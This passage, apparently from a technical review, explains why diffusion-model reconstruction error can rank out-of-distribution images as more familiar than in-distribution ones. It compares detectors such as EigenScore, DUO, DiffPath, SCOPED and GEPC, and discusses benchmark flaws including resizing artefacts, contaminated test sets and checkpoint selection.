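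Javid and colleagues estimated both terms with trained networks, using CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100 as ID and house numbers as OOD. They used a house-number denoiser for this measurement only. House numbers were easier to denoise, and M offset only 18% to 51% of the difference. The estimated terms added up to within 8.3% of the observed gap, and within 1.3% at low noise, although trained networks only approximate ideal ones. The measurement confirms that the mechanism occurs in practice, but it covered only the two most strongly inverted pairs in their benchmark, so the mechanism may not explain every inversion.

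The formula simplifies at the highest noise levels, where xₜ contains almost no information about the input and the ideal denoiser returns the average ID image. The gap is then the total variance of the OOD data, minus that of the ID data, plus the squared distance between their means. Dull images close to the average ID image therefore have the smallest errors, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' observation that images with low pixel variance are easy to reconstruct.

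The result applies to squared error after one ideal denoising step. Several detectors that instead generate a sharp image in many steps and compare it with the input using LPIPS, which the result does not cover, ranked house numbers correctly.

### Two familiar points and an unfamiliar one between them

A one-dimensional example shows how an ideal denoiser comes to favour the wrong input. Suppose the ID inputs are +1 and −1, equally often, and the OOD input is always 0. The ideal denoiser is

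D_ID(xₜ) = tanh(a·xₜ / b²)

tanh rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0. A large positive xₜ almost certainly came from +1, so the denoiser returns a value close to +1. When xₜ is near zero, either ID point could have produced it, so the denoiser returns a value near zero, between the two ID points. This value matches neither of them, but it reconstructs the OOD input accurately.

| a/b | Mean squared error, OOD | Mean squared error, ID |
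|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (heavy noise) | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 3 (light noise) | 0.75 | under 0.01 |

The decomposition gives the same answer. The best denoiser for the OOD data always returns 0 without error, so R_OOD is 0. At a/b = 0.5, R_ID is 0.80 and M is 0.17, which makes Δ = −0.63. At a/b = 3, R_ID is almost zero and M is 0.75, so the OOD data correctly have the higher error. The two errors are equal when a/b is slightly above 1.

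Javid and colleagues prove a more general version. Their ID data lie on two parallel sheets a distance ω apart, their OOD data lie on the plane halfway between, and all the data vary in the same way along the sheets. The separation of the sheets, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is

ζ = ω·a/b

By the theorem, OOD data have the smaller average error below one positive threshold, and ID data have the smaller average error above a second, higher threshold. Errors along the sheets have the same average for ID and OOD data, so they cancel and only errors across the sheets affect the comparison. The one-dimensional example represents the direction across the sheets with ω = 2, so its a/b values of 0.5 and 3 correspond to ζ = 1 and ζ = 6.

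Less noise corrects the order here, but an engineer who does not know where the OOD data lie cannot tell how much less is enough. In other cases no noise level works. Suppose the ID and OOD data are Gaussian with the same mean, but the ID variance is 1 and the OOD variance is 0.25. At a = b, the ideal denoiser has an average error of 0.50 on ID inputs and 0.31 on OOD inputs, and the OOD error is lower at every other noise level too. In one dimension, each of these OOD points could plausibly be an ID point. In hundreds of dimensions, their distance from the mean would distinguish them from ID points, but their reconstruction error would still be lower.

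### The spread behind the average

Near the midpoint, the denoiser outputs an average of two very different possibilities. This average happens to match the OOD input, so the reconstruction error is low even though the possibilities are far apart. A detector can still measure their spread.

The posterior covariance describes this spread: it is the covariance matrix of the clean ID inputs that could have produced a given xₜ. In the one-dimensional example it is a single number, 1 − D_ID(xₜ)², which is largest when +1 and −1 are equally likely given xₜ. At a/b = 1 its average is 0.61 for the OOD input and 0.45 for the ID inputs, so it ranks them correctly, even though the OOD input has the lower reconstruction error (0.39 against 0.45). At a/b = 0.5 the order is still correct, but the averages, 0.83 and 0.80, are so close that noise could easily hide the difference.

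The two-sheet theorem extends this. At every noise level between the extremes, the total posterior variance is higher on average for OOD inputs, because noised OOD inputs fall near the midplane more often than noised ID inputs do. The sum of the K largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance, which are the variances in the K most uncertain directions, is also higher on average for OOD inputs, provided that the variance from not knowing which sheet an input came from is among those K. If K is small and the sheets are close together, the variances along the sheets can be larger and fill all K places.

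Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, built a detector on these eigenvalues. They calculate them from the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes:

posterior covariance = (b²/a) · Jacobian of D_ID

A denoiser is therefore also sensitive to small changes in its input when several clean inputs are about equally likely. For example, tanh is steepest at zero, where a small change in xₜ makes either +1 or −1 more likely.

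For a 32 × 32 colour image, the Jacobian has over nine million entries, so EigenScore estimates only the largest eigenvalues:

1. Choose a random direction v and run the denoiser on xₜ + c·v and xₜ − c·v, where c is small.
2. Divide the difference between the two outputs by 2c. The result approximates the Jacobian times v.
3. Use the result, rescaled, as the next direction. After a few rounds, v points in the direction of greatest sensitivity, and the size of the output difference gives the eigenvalue.

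The method finds several eigenvalues at once by keeping several directions at right angles to one another. Shoushtari and colleagues repeat this for several noise levels and random draws of noise, standardise the eigenvalue sums using ID data and add them up. The largest eigenvalue was the most informative. Adding the second and third helped on some pairs of datasets but lowered the average AUROC in an ablation from 0.840 to 0.834.

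Shoushtari and colleagues justify the method by claiming that the denoising error is guaranteed to be larger on OOD data, but the one-dimensional example contradicts this. Their inequality shows only that D_ID has a larger error on OOD data than D_OOD does (0.17 against 0 in the example). A detector compares D_ID's error on OOD data with its error on ID data (0.17 against 0.80), and the inequality does not cover that comparison. The decomposition in the DUO paper, which Shoushtari also co-wrote, contains the term missing from this argument.

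The same argument treats denoising error and posterior variance as interchangeable. Their averages are equal on ID inputs but not on OOD inputs. For the OOD input in the example, they add up to 1, so the variance is high when the error is low. The covariance can therefore still detect OOD inputs when they are reconstructed better than ID inputs, for a reason missing from the original argument.

A second disagreement concerns heavy noise. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that every eigenvalue of the posterior covariance approaches the variance of the noise. Javid and colleagues prove, for mixtures of Gaussians, that the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the ID data. The example supports Javid and colleagues, because its posterior variance approaches 1 as noise increases. Under either account, all inputs end up with nearly the same eigenvalues, and detection did get worse as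 noise increased in the EigenScore experiments.

Posterior covariance can also fail to detect OOD inputs. For the two Gaussians above, the posterior variance at a = b is 0.5 for every input, so it cannot distinguish ID from OOD inputs. The variance can also be lower for OOD inputs than for ID ones. If we move the OOD point in the one-dimensional example from 0 to 3 and set a/b to 1, the denoiser assigns high probability to the input having come from +1, and the average variance is about 0.05, against 0.45 for ID inputs. The squared error is about 4.1, so reconstruction error detects this point even though posterior covariance does not. On real images, an EigenScore ablation with CIFAR-100 as ID and celebrity faces as OOD gave an AUROC of 0.448, which is below chance.

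### Probing the inside of the denoiser

DUO, short for "dual readouts", supplements the reconstruction error with a sensitivity measured at a layer inside the denoiser rather than at its output. A toy example by Javid and colleagues shows how sensitivity differs from the features that other detectors compare. ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs between 2 and 2.5. A layer computes the feature x for ID inputs and 2(x − 2) for OOD inputs, so the feature values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases. A detector that uses only those values can do no better than chance. But the feature changes twice as fast for OOD inputs, so a detector that measures the rate of change separates the two groups perfectly.

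To measure it in a network, DUO adds noise to the image and picks 32 random directions. For each direction vⱼ, it runs the network on two slightly shifted copies and compares the activations φ of the chosen layer:

rⱼ = (φ(xₜ + δ·vⱼ) − φ(xₜ − δ·vⱼ)) / 2δ

The shift δ is 0.1. In the toy example, shifting the ID input of 0.5 changes the feature from 0.4 to 0.6, a response of 1. Shifting the OOD input of 2.25 changes it from 0.3 to 0.7, a response of 2. In a network, each response is a long vector, and DUO stacks the 32 vectors as the rows of a matrix R. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of R·Rᵀ, which is only 32 × 32. A large score means the layer responds strongly in a few directions. Summing all 32 eigenvalues instead lowered average AUROC from 0.897 to 0.862.

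The argument for using an inner layer is that later layers can shrink a useful response. In the two-sheet model, the ideal denoiser can compute the probability that an input came from the upper sheet, then multiply it by the distance ω to get a position. This multiplication shrinks the response when ω is less than 1. For example, when ω = 0.5, the squared response of the probability is at most 1/32 at the inner layer, which falls to 1/128 at the output. The squared responses along the sheets are each 1/50, so the three largest eigenvalues include the useful response at the inner layer but not at the output.

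This proves that the loss can occur, but not that it does in a trained network, and Javid and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the theory which layer to use. Their measurements do support measuring sensitivity at intermediate layers. With house numbers as OOD, the best intermediate layers were more sensitive to OOD than to ID images, while the output was about equally sensitive to both or less sensitive to OOD images. Javid and colleagues also sorted the activations of CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters. The response in an image's most sensitive direction matched changes in its cluster membership better than it matched random combinations of features. We would expect this if sensitivity reflects uncertainty about which kind of familiar image the input resembles.

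### Choosing layers and weights from familiar data

DUO chooses all its settings using 500 held-out ID images. To choose the layer, it makes copies of these images, rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or flipped vertically, and uses the copies as stand-ins for OOD data. For each candidate layer, it computes the AUROC for separating the copies from the originals by sensitivity, averaged over the transformations and five noise levels. It keeps the layer with the highest average, which was 0.87 for CIFAR-10 and 0.69 for house numbers. Both chosen layers were in the part of the network that rebuilds the image, well before the output.

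DUO uses the three noise levels at which the sensitivity is most stable on unaltered ID images, meaning those with the smallest ratios of standard deviation to mean. It weights each level in proportion to the inverse of its ratio, so ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 give weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Scoring an image takes 197 runs of the network, with two for each of 32 directions at each of the three noise levels and one at each of five levels for the reconstruction error.

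DUO then standardises both signals on ID data and adds them:

S = γ·z_R + (1 − γ)·z_J

Here z_R is the standardised reconstruction error, z_J is the standardised sensitivity, and γ sets the balance. If Δ_R and Δ_J are the amounts by which the two signals rise on OOD data, and ρ is their correlation on ID data, the weight that best separates the averages is

γ = (Δ_R − ρ·Δ_J) / ((1 − ρ)(Δ_R + Δ_J))

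as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The correlation comes directly from ID images, and the altered copies again replace the unknown OOD data. For CIFAR-10, Δ_R was 0.439, Δ_J was 2.629 and ρ was −0.096, so γ came to 0.206 and sensitivity supplied most of the score. For celebrity faces, γ was 0.507.

Javid and colleagues also ran each signal alone. The table gives AUROC for five of their 12 pairs and the average over all 12.

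| ID and OOD images | Reconstruction error | Sensitivity | Both (DUO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100, CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| Average of 12 pairs | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

Sensitivity stays accurate on both of the badly inverted pairs, which is the strongest evidence for the method. Reconstruction error contributes most when house numbers are the in-distribution data, because the out-of-distribution photographs are harder to denoise than the house numbers. Combining the two measures can also make detection worse. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, including reconstruction error makes house numbers harder to detect, and including sensitivity makes faces harder to detect.

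The decomposition of the error gap explains why the calibration cannot predict the first of these problems. Rotating or flipping an image only rearranges its pixels, and Gaussian noise has the same distribution after rearrangement. The altered copies are therefore exactly as hard to denoise as the originals when each set has its own ideal denoiser. R_OOD then equals R_ID, and the gap equals M, which is never negative. With a denoiser that is ideal for the originals, these stand-ins can show reconstruction error to be uninformative at worst, never inverted. The estimates of Δ_R were positive for all four ID datasets, including the two for which house-number images had lower error than the ID images. Stand-ins that are easier to denoise than the originals, such as blurred copies, might reveal the risk, but using them would require an assumption about the OOD data.

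As a diagnostic, Javid and colleagues chose the layer and noise levels using real OOD images from one extra dataset instead of the stand-ins, and average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920. With CIFAR-100 as ID and faces as OOD, it rose from 0.544 to 0.769. Because faces were also used to make the choice, an engineer could not expect that result in practice, though it shows what a better-informed choice could achieve.

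### Flagging values that are too low as well as too high

EigenScore and DUO still assume that OOD inputs have higher scores. Another way to handle inversion is to drop that assumption and flag any score that is unusually high or low for ID data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) introduces DiffPath, which detects out-of-distribution images without reconstructing them. It runs a diffusion process without randomness, moving each image along a fixed path until it resembles pure noise. At each step, the network's noise prediction sets the direction and speed of the next move. DiffPath records the size of these predictions, which measures how fast the image is moving, and how much they change from one step to the next, which approximates the curvature of the path.

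The theory behind DiffPath relates the difference between two distributions to the difference between their noise predictions, but it does not predict which distribution will have the larger values. Heng and colleagues therefore compute the statistic for ID training images, fit a smooth density to the results, and treat a test image as suspicious if its value has low density. If most ID values lie between 10 and 12, for example, values of 5 and 17 are both suspicious. Shoushtari and colleagues found that with a CIFAR-10 model, both the speed and the curvature were lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, so a fixed rule that high values are OOD would have failed.

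DiffPath can use a diffusion model trained on other data and fit only a density to the ID data, whereas EigenScore and DUO need a diffusion model trained on the ID data. With a model trained on ImageNet, the curvature statistic separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.091 for the ordinary likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The model must still be trained on some images, since DiffPath averaged 0.501 with random weights.

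Reducing a path to one number loses information. A photographic negative follows a mirror-image path with the same speed and curvature as the original, so the single-number version of DiffPath scored 0.500 on CIFAR-10 against its own negatives. Heng and colleagues responded with a six-number version that sums the first, second and third powers of the predictions and of their changes. The odd powers preserve the sign. For example, predictions of (1, −2) give sums of −1, 5 and −7, while the mirrored predictions (−1, 2) give 1, 5 and 7. This version scored 0.994. Javid and colleagues list DiffPathV2, a 2025 successor by Abdi and colleagues, among the methods based on path geometry.

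Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, also fit a density to ID values, but their statistic compares the slope of the log-density with its curvature. If p is the density of the noised data and s = −∇log p(x), it is

T(x) = ‖s‖² / κ

where κ, the curvature, is the sum over all directions of how fast s changes. For samples from p, the averages of the numerator and the denominator are equal under standard conditions, so T should be near 1 for typical ID inputs.

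For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, for example, T is the squared distance from the centre divided by 100. Typical samples are about 10 from the centre, so their T is close to 1. A point at a distance of 20 has T = 4, and the centre, where the density peaks, has T = 0. This low value at the centre is why T might catch inputs that are too simple. The statistic applies the typical-set idea that Nalisnick and colleagues used for likelihood, but it uses the local shape of the density instead of its value.

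The equality holds on average but not for each input, and the curvature can even be negative between two clusters, as it is at the midpoint of the one-dimensional example when a/b is 3. Barkley and colleagues describe the link between T and typicality as a hypothesis. They also found that raw values of T are not comparable across datasets and models, so they measure how unusual T is relative to ID data rather than how far it is from 1. For images, they compute it at a very low noise level and a moderate one, which they choose from ID data, and keep the more suspicious result. Estimating the curvature with one random direction takes about as much computation as one more run of the network.

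One could fit a density to reconstruction errors in the same way and treat unusually small errors as suspicious. But this would cause false alarms on plain, familiar images, which also have small errors. Statistics such as T help only if they depend less on how plain an image is.

### Consistency under flips and rotations

*GEPC* (2026), another detector from Rouzoumka and colleagues, tests whether a pretrained diffusion model's predictions agree with one another, rather than measuring the size of the error. If the ID data look much the same after flips, rotations or shifts, and the network trained on such altered copies, then altering an image should alter the prediction in the same way. For example, the noise predicted for a mirrored photograph should be roughly the mirror image of the noise predicted for the original. *GEPC* measures departures from this rule across noise levels and transformations.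 The rule should hold for ID inputs, where the model has learned the symmetry, and break for inputs that violate the symmetry or lie far from the training data.

This could still work when unfamiliar inputs are reconstructed better than familiar ones, because two predictions can both have low error and still disagree. Its weakness is the assumption about symmetry. Photographs of faces look natural when mirrored but not when turned upside down, so the transformations have to suit the data. The assumption also conflicts with DUO's calibration, which uses rotated ID images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. If a model has learned to treat rotated images as familiar, they make poor stand-ins. If it has not, inconsistency under rotation doesn't show that an image is unfamiliar.

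## How detection accuracy is measured and compared

Researchers compare these detectors mostly by AUROC on a few public image datasets. The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on which datasets they choose, so a score means little without the details of the test.

### The usual tests

In the most common test, researchers train a model on one dataset and check whether it flags images from another. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA serve as both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Photographs of scenes and surfaces usually serve only as OOD data. *Model Reprogramming Outperforms Fine-tuning on Out-of-distribution Data in Text-Image Encoders* (2024) lists 8,925 images in iSUN, 10,000 in the resized version of LSUN and 5,640 in Textures.

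This test needs no manual labelling, because every image from the second dataset counts as OOD. This also makes a high score hard to interpret, since the two datasets differ in sharpness, colour and background as well as in subject, and the detector could be using any of these differences. A low score indicates a serious defect, because a person can tell a house number from a photograph of a horse at a glance.

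The one-class test uses a single dataset. *Targeted collapse regularized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2023), which adds a penalty on long codes to an ordinary autoencoder, runs ten experiments on CIFAR-10, each treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalous. The model trains on about 4,000 images of the normal class, and the test set has 1,000 normal images and 9,000 anomalies. Because all the images come from the same collection, the detector can't succeed just by recognising an image's source. However, the ID data are unusually uniform, and a deployed model often has to accept many kinds of input. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* uses somewhat more varied ID data by treating three digits as normal.

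One-class results are usually averaged over classes, and the scores for individual classes can differ greatly. In the comparison in *Targeted collapse*, a VAE has an AUROC of 0.748 when deer are the normal class but 0.386 when either cars or trucks are. Its average of 0.583 suggests a weak detector, but for cars and trucks the ranking is inverted, so normal images tend to score as more anomalous than the others. Photographs of deer may be easier to reconstruct than photographs of vehicles, which would produce this pattern even if the model had learned nothing about deer.

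Near-OOD tests use datasets with similar content, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and come closer to asking whether a detector notices a new kind of object. Javid and colleagues ran four such pairs when they tested DUO, their detector that combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of a diffusion model's inner features:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
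|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.952 | 0.855 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.899 | 0.755 |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.592 | 0.558 |
| GEPC | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.570 | 0.457 |

DiffPath detects TinyImageNet almost perfectly, but it scores only slightly above chance, or below it, when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets are both CIFAR. A detector that recognised unfamiliar objects should have some success in both cases. As with the feature detector of Yang and colleagues, DiffPath may be responding to differences in how the images were prepared.

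### Seven diffusion detectors on twelve pairs

The main benchmark in the DUO paper uses CelebA, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Each dataset serves as the in-distribution (ID) set against each of the other three, which makes 12 pairs. The table gives the average AUROC over the three pairs for each ID dataset, the average over all 12, and the lowest single result.

| Detector | CelebA as ID | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID | SVHN as ID | All 12 pairs | Lowest pair |
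|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.680 | 0.995 | 0.897 | 0.544 |
| EigenScore | 0.932 | 0.854 | 0.577 | 0.989 | 0.838 | 0.427 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.947 | 0.735 | 0.609 | 0.977 | 0.817 | 0.462 |
| DiffPathV2 | 0.988 | 0.736 | 0.573 | 0.942 | 0.810 | 0.483 |
| GEPC | 0.945 | 0.756 | 0.569 | 0.868 | 0.784 | 0.427 |
| DiffPath | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.695 | 0.729 | 0.784 | 0.328 |
| LMD | 0.895 | 0.752 | 0.637 | 0.800 | 0.771 | 0.569 |

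DUO has the highest overall average, but much of that average comes from easy pairs. Faces and house numbers are narrow categories, and DUO makes almost no mistakes when either is the ID dataset. CIFAR-100 is far more varied, and every detector has difficulty when it is the ID dataset. DDPM-OOD scores 0.462 against CIFAR-10 and DUO scores 0.544 against CelebA, both close to chance. DiffPath has the best average with CIFAR-100 as ID, but ties for fifth overall.

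The choice of pairs also affects the ranking. On the six pairs with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID, DUO still leads with 0.796 and EigenScore follows with 0.716, but DDPM-OOD, third on the full benchmark, drops to 0.672, behind DiffPath (0.709) and LMD (0.695). With small ImageNet photographs as ID and house numbers and textures as OOD, DUO averages 0.882 and DDPM-OOD 0.389, the lowest of the six detectors tested. The main claim of *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) was that OOD methods are inconsistent across datasets.

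Some differences in AUROC are too small to distinguish from sampling error. Javid and colleagues tested each dataset pair with 500 ID and 500 OOD images. With samples of that size, the standard error is about 0.018 for an AUROC near 0.5 and about 0.011 for one near 0.88. EigenScore's lead over DUO on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, 0.880 to 0.876, is smaller than that error. The gap between their overall averages, 0.059, is much too large for sampling error to explain.

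A more serious reservation is that DUO's designers also ran the comparison. They reasonably used other researchers' official code where it existed and published settings elsewhere. But developers usually know their own method better than the ones they compare it with, and they choose the benchmark. The DUO paper followed the protocol of the EigenScore paper, whose lead author also co-wrote the DUO paper, so the two highest-ranked methods come from overlapping teams.

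The set-up may also have affected DiffPath's results. Javid and colleagues ran DiffPath with a single diffusion model trained on CelebA, while DUO used a separate model for each ID dataset. This is a legitimate test, because DiffPath is meant to work with a model trained on other data. However, the benchmark sometimes treated CelebA as OOD even though DiffPath's model had been trained on it. DiffPath's lowest result, 0.328, was with house numbers as ID and CelebA as OOD.

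### What the run times measure

Javid and colleagues also timed six of the detectors on one A100, a data-centre processor, with one image at a time:

| Detector | Network runs per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 |

DUO runs its network about 20 times as often as DiffPath but takes the same time, because its runs are independent and the processor can do many at once, whereas each of DiffPath's steps needs the result of the previous one. This helps when a single image arrives and the processor is otherwise idle. When thousands of images are waiting on a server, total computation matters more, so DUO's speed advantage over slower methods such as DDPM-OOD may be smaller than the times in the table suggest.

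The timing for DDPM-OOD was measured on a lighter version than its developers recommend. Graham and colleagues used 5,050 network runs per image for their main results, and their version with the fewest runs that still performed well used 637. At the speed Javid and colleagues measured, 5,050 runs would take about 52 seconds.

### Why published figures disagree

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC of DDPM-OOD is 0.979 in the original paper by Graham and colleagues, 0.973 according to Yang and colleagues, and 0.944 according to Javid and colleagues. The last figure is lower than the original on every pair that the report's earlier table shares with the DUO benchmark:

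| ID and OOD images | Graham and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.979 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.685 | 0.642 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.922 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.963 |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap on the first pair, because an AUROC of 0.944 on 1,000 images has a standard error of only about 0.008. Possible causes include the reduced number of network runs and Javid and colleagues' use of differently trained diffusion models. Neither group necessarily made a mistake, but subtracting one paper's figure from another's doesn't measure the difference between two methods.

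Scores for older methods also differ between papers. Gong and colleagues reported an average of 0.609 for their memory autoencoder on one-class CIFAR-10, while the comparison in *Targeted collapse* lists it at 0.585. On MNIST, the two figures are 0.975 and 0.952.

Averages are even harder to compare, because papers choose different OOD datasets. Yang and colleagues report an average of 0.782 for DDPM-OOD over seven OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as ID. The average would be 0.852 without Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters on which the method scored 0.359. With the same ID dataset, DDPM-OOD averages 0.735 over the three OOD datasets in the DUO benchmark.

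Reported speeds differ even more. Yang and colleagues report that DDPM-OOD processes 11.4 images per second, about 41 times the speed reported in the DUO paper. Large batches, fewer denoising steps or different hardware could each explain part of the difference.

The OpenOOD benchmark, first released in 2022, removes some of these differences by standardising near-OOD and far-OOD tests so that methods are evaluated on the same images. For ImageNet, it includes sets such as Textures, iNaturalist and NINCO, a hand-checked collection of images outside the ImageNet classes. Researchers have found several faults in the test images, which standardisation doesn't correct.

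### Clues left by resizing

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the commonly used copies of LSUN and TinyImageNet. CIFAR images measure 32 × 32 pixels, so larger photographs have to be cropped or shrunk to match. One copy of each dataset contains random crops, and the other contains whole images shrunk to size. The paper also introduced a shrunken copy of iSUN.

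Shrinking an image can leave artefacts. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Reducing a 256 × 256 image to 32 × 32 this way keeps one pixel in 64. Adjacent pixels in the result were eight pixels apart in the original, so they may differ sharply, and thin lines break up or vanish. A better method averages nearby pixels, which gives a smoother image.

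*CSI* (2020) found that the resized LSUN and ImageNet images contain artificial noise from faulty image operations. Total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, was enough to detect these images surprisingly well. For example, a row of pixels with values 10, 12, 11 and 13 has a total variation of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, while a row with 10, 40, 12 and 38 has 30 + 28 + 26 = 84. Because total variation does not identify what an image shows, *CSI* introduced corrected copies, including one with 1,000 LSUN images from each of ten scene classes. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) shows the same artefacts in the earlier resized images.

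*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tested how much the resizing method affects measured accuracy. It shrank the original LSUN photographs with several kinds of interpolation and ran leading detectors on each version, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution datasets. Nearest-neighbour interpolation produced the images most like the standard LSUN copy, and the existing detectors had unusually low false-positive rates on them. Part of the detectors' apparent accuracy on LSUN therefore comes from artifacts of shrinking the images.

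This flaw probably favours reconstruction detectors in particular, because jagged edges and pixel noise are hard to reproduce and raise the reconstruction error even when the content of the image is familiar. The standard copies are still in use. Yang and colleagues include resized LSUN and iSUN in their tests, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses resized versions of LSUN, iSUN and Places365.

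Networks can pick up traces of resizing that people don't see. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) trained networks to tell which of several web collections an image came from. It also trained them on only the difference between each image and a copy that had been shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels and enlarged again. One network identified the right collection 88.46% of the time from these differences, compared with 84.21% from the ordinary images. Two other networks also did better with the differences. These networks learned from images labeled by collection, but reconstruction detectors don't have such labels and may not all use these traces.

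### Familiar images in the OOD set

OOD sets for ImageNet often contain ID objects, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many things. *ICONIC-444* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. A whole OOD category can overlap an ID class, as "hayfield" overlaps "hay". An ID object can also appear by chance in an image of something else, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

*In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, measured how in-distribution (ID) objects in four popular out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets affect detection results. Removing the images that contained ID objects substantially improved the measured performance of both detectors it tested, and in some cases cut the false-positive rate by more than half. This contamination penalises good detectors the most, because they are the most likely to recognise the ID objects.

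Suppose an OOD set has 1,000 images, but 300 of them show ID objects. A perfect detector scores those 300 like other ID images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, it accepts 285 of them, so its FPR95 is 0.285 instead of 0. Its AUROC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 instead of 1.

ID test sets can also contain out-of-distribution images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) starts from a project that relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found 2,597 that fit none of the 1,000 classes. That is 5.2%, just over the 5% that an FPR95 threshold may reject. A detector that correctly flagged all of them would accept at most 94.8% of the supposed ID images, and would have to loosen its threshold to reach 95%.

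*Fi-ImageNet-1k* checks these misfits and turns them into an OOD set. The images were collected in the same way as the rest of ImageNet, which avoids a weakness of NINCO, whose images come from elsewhere and may differ in appearance. However, the set is better suited to testing classifiers than unsupervised reconstruction detectors. A reconstruction model trained on unlabelled ImageNet images is trained without the 1,000 class labels, and its training set presumably includes similar misfits because it was gathered in the same way, so these images are arguably ID for that model.

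Pretrained networks make it even harder to say which inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). *ICONIC-444* warns that a pretrained model may already have seen images like those in the OOD set, which inflates its score. This concern applies to feature detectors such as the one by Yang and colleagues, which uses an encoder trained with ImageNet labels. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the encoder may have trained on some of the images it later helps to flag as OOD.

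### When a low score is the benchmark's fault

An AUROC below 0.5 usually suggests an inverted score, but a mistake in the test can also cause it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes such a case from a collection of scanned documents. The detector measured how far a document's features lay from those of the ID training documents. With memos as the OOD class, AUROC was 0.326 because the model had trained on memos and the detector's ID reference documents still included them. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, AUROC rose to 0.911.

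He proposes a test for this kind of leak. A simple classifier with labels for both groups should separate a leaked class almost perfectly, because the model has already learned that class. If it does, but the best unsupervised detector scores below 0.65, the class may have leaked. In controlled experiments, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean settings.

Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of datasets. Only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 triggered the test, which he attributes to the difficulty of the pair, not to a leak. In the DUO benchmark, the same pair produced the lowest score for four of the seven detectors in the table, probably also because the task is hard. However, the audit used classifier features and didn't examine reconstruction error.

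Balachandran also discusses two broader critiques. Ascarate and colleagues (2026) found that one-class tests become ill-posed when the model represents the held-out class much like the normal ones, which can make scores collapse or invert. Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes can tell whether an input's features are atypical, but that this is different from telling whether the input comes from another distribution. Their argument concerns supervised detectors, but reconstruction error has a similar limitation because it measures how well a model can copy an input.

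### Choosing a model with anomalies

A network changes throughout training, so researchers have to choose which saved version, or checkpoint, to use. You et al. saw AUROC peak and then fall while the training loss kept improving. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) reports a similar decline when the training set contains some anomalies, as the autoencoder gradually learns to reconstruct them and their error no longer differs from that of normal images. A researcher who picks the checkpoint at the peak will report a much better result than one who trains to the end.

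Finding the checkpoint where detection accuracy peaks requires anomalies to test on. *Targeted collapse* saves 100 checkpoints, one every 20 batches, and keeps the one that performs best on a validation set. It chooses the learning rate, penalty strength and bottleneck size in the same way. The CIFAR-10 validation set has 10,000 images, but each class has only 5,000 training images, so most of the set must come from classes that count as anomalous. The paper's "validation performance" is therefore presumably an AUROC computed with anomalies. The paper uses the same settings for every choice of normal class, which limits how closely the settings can be tuned to any one class.

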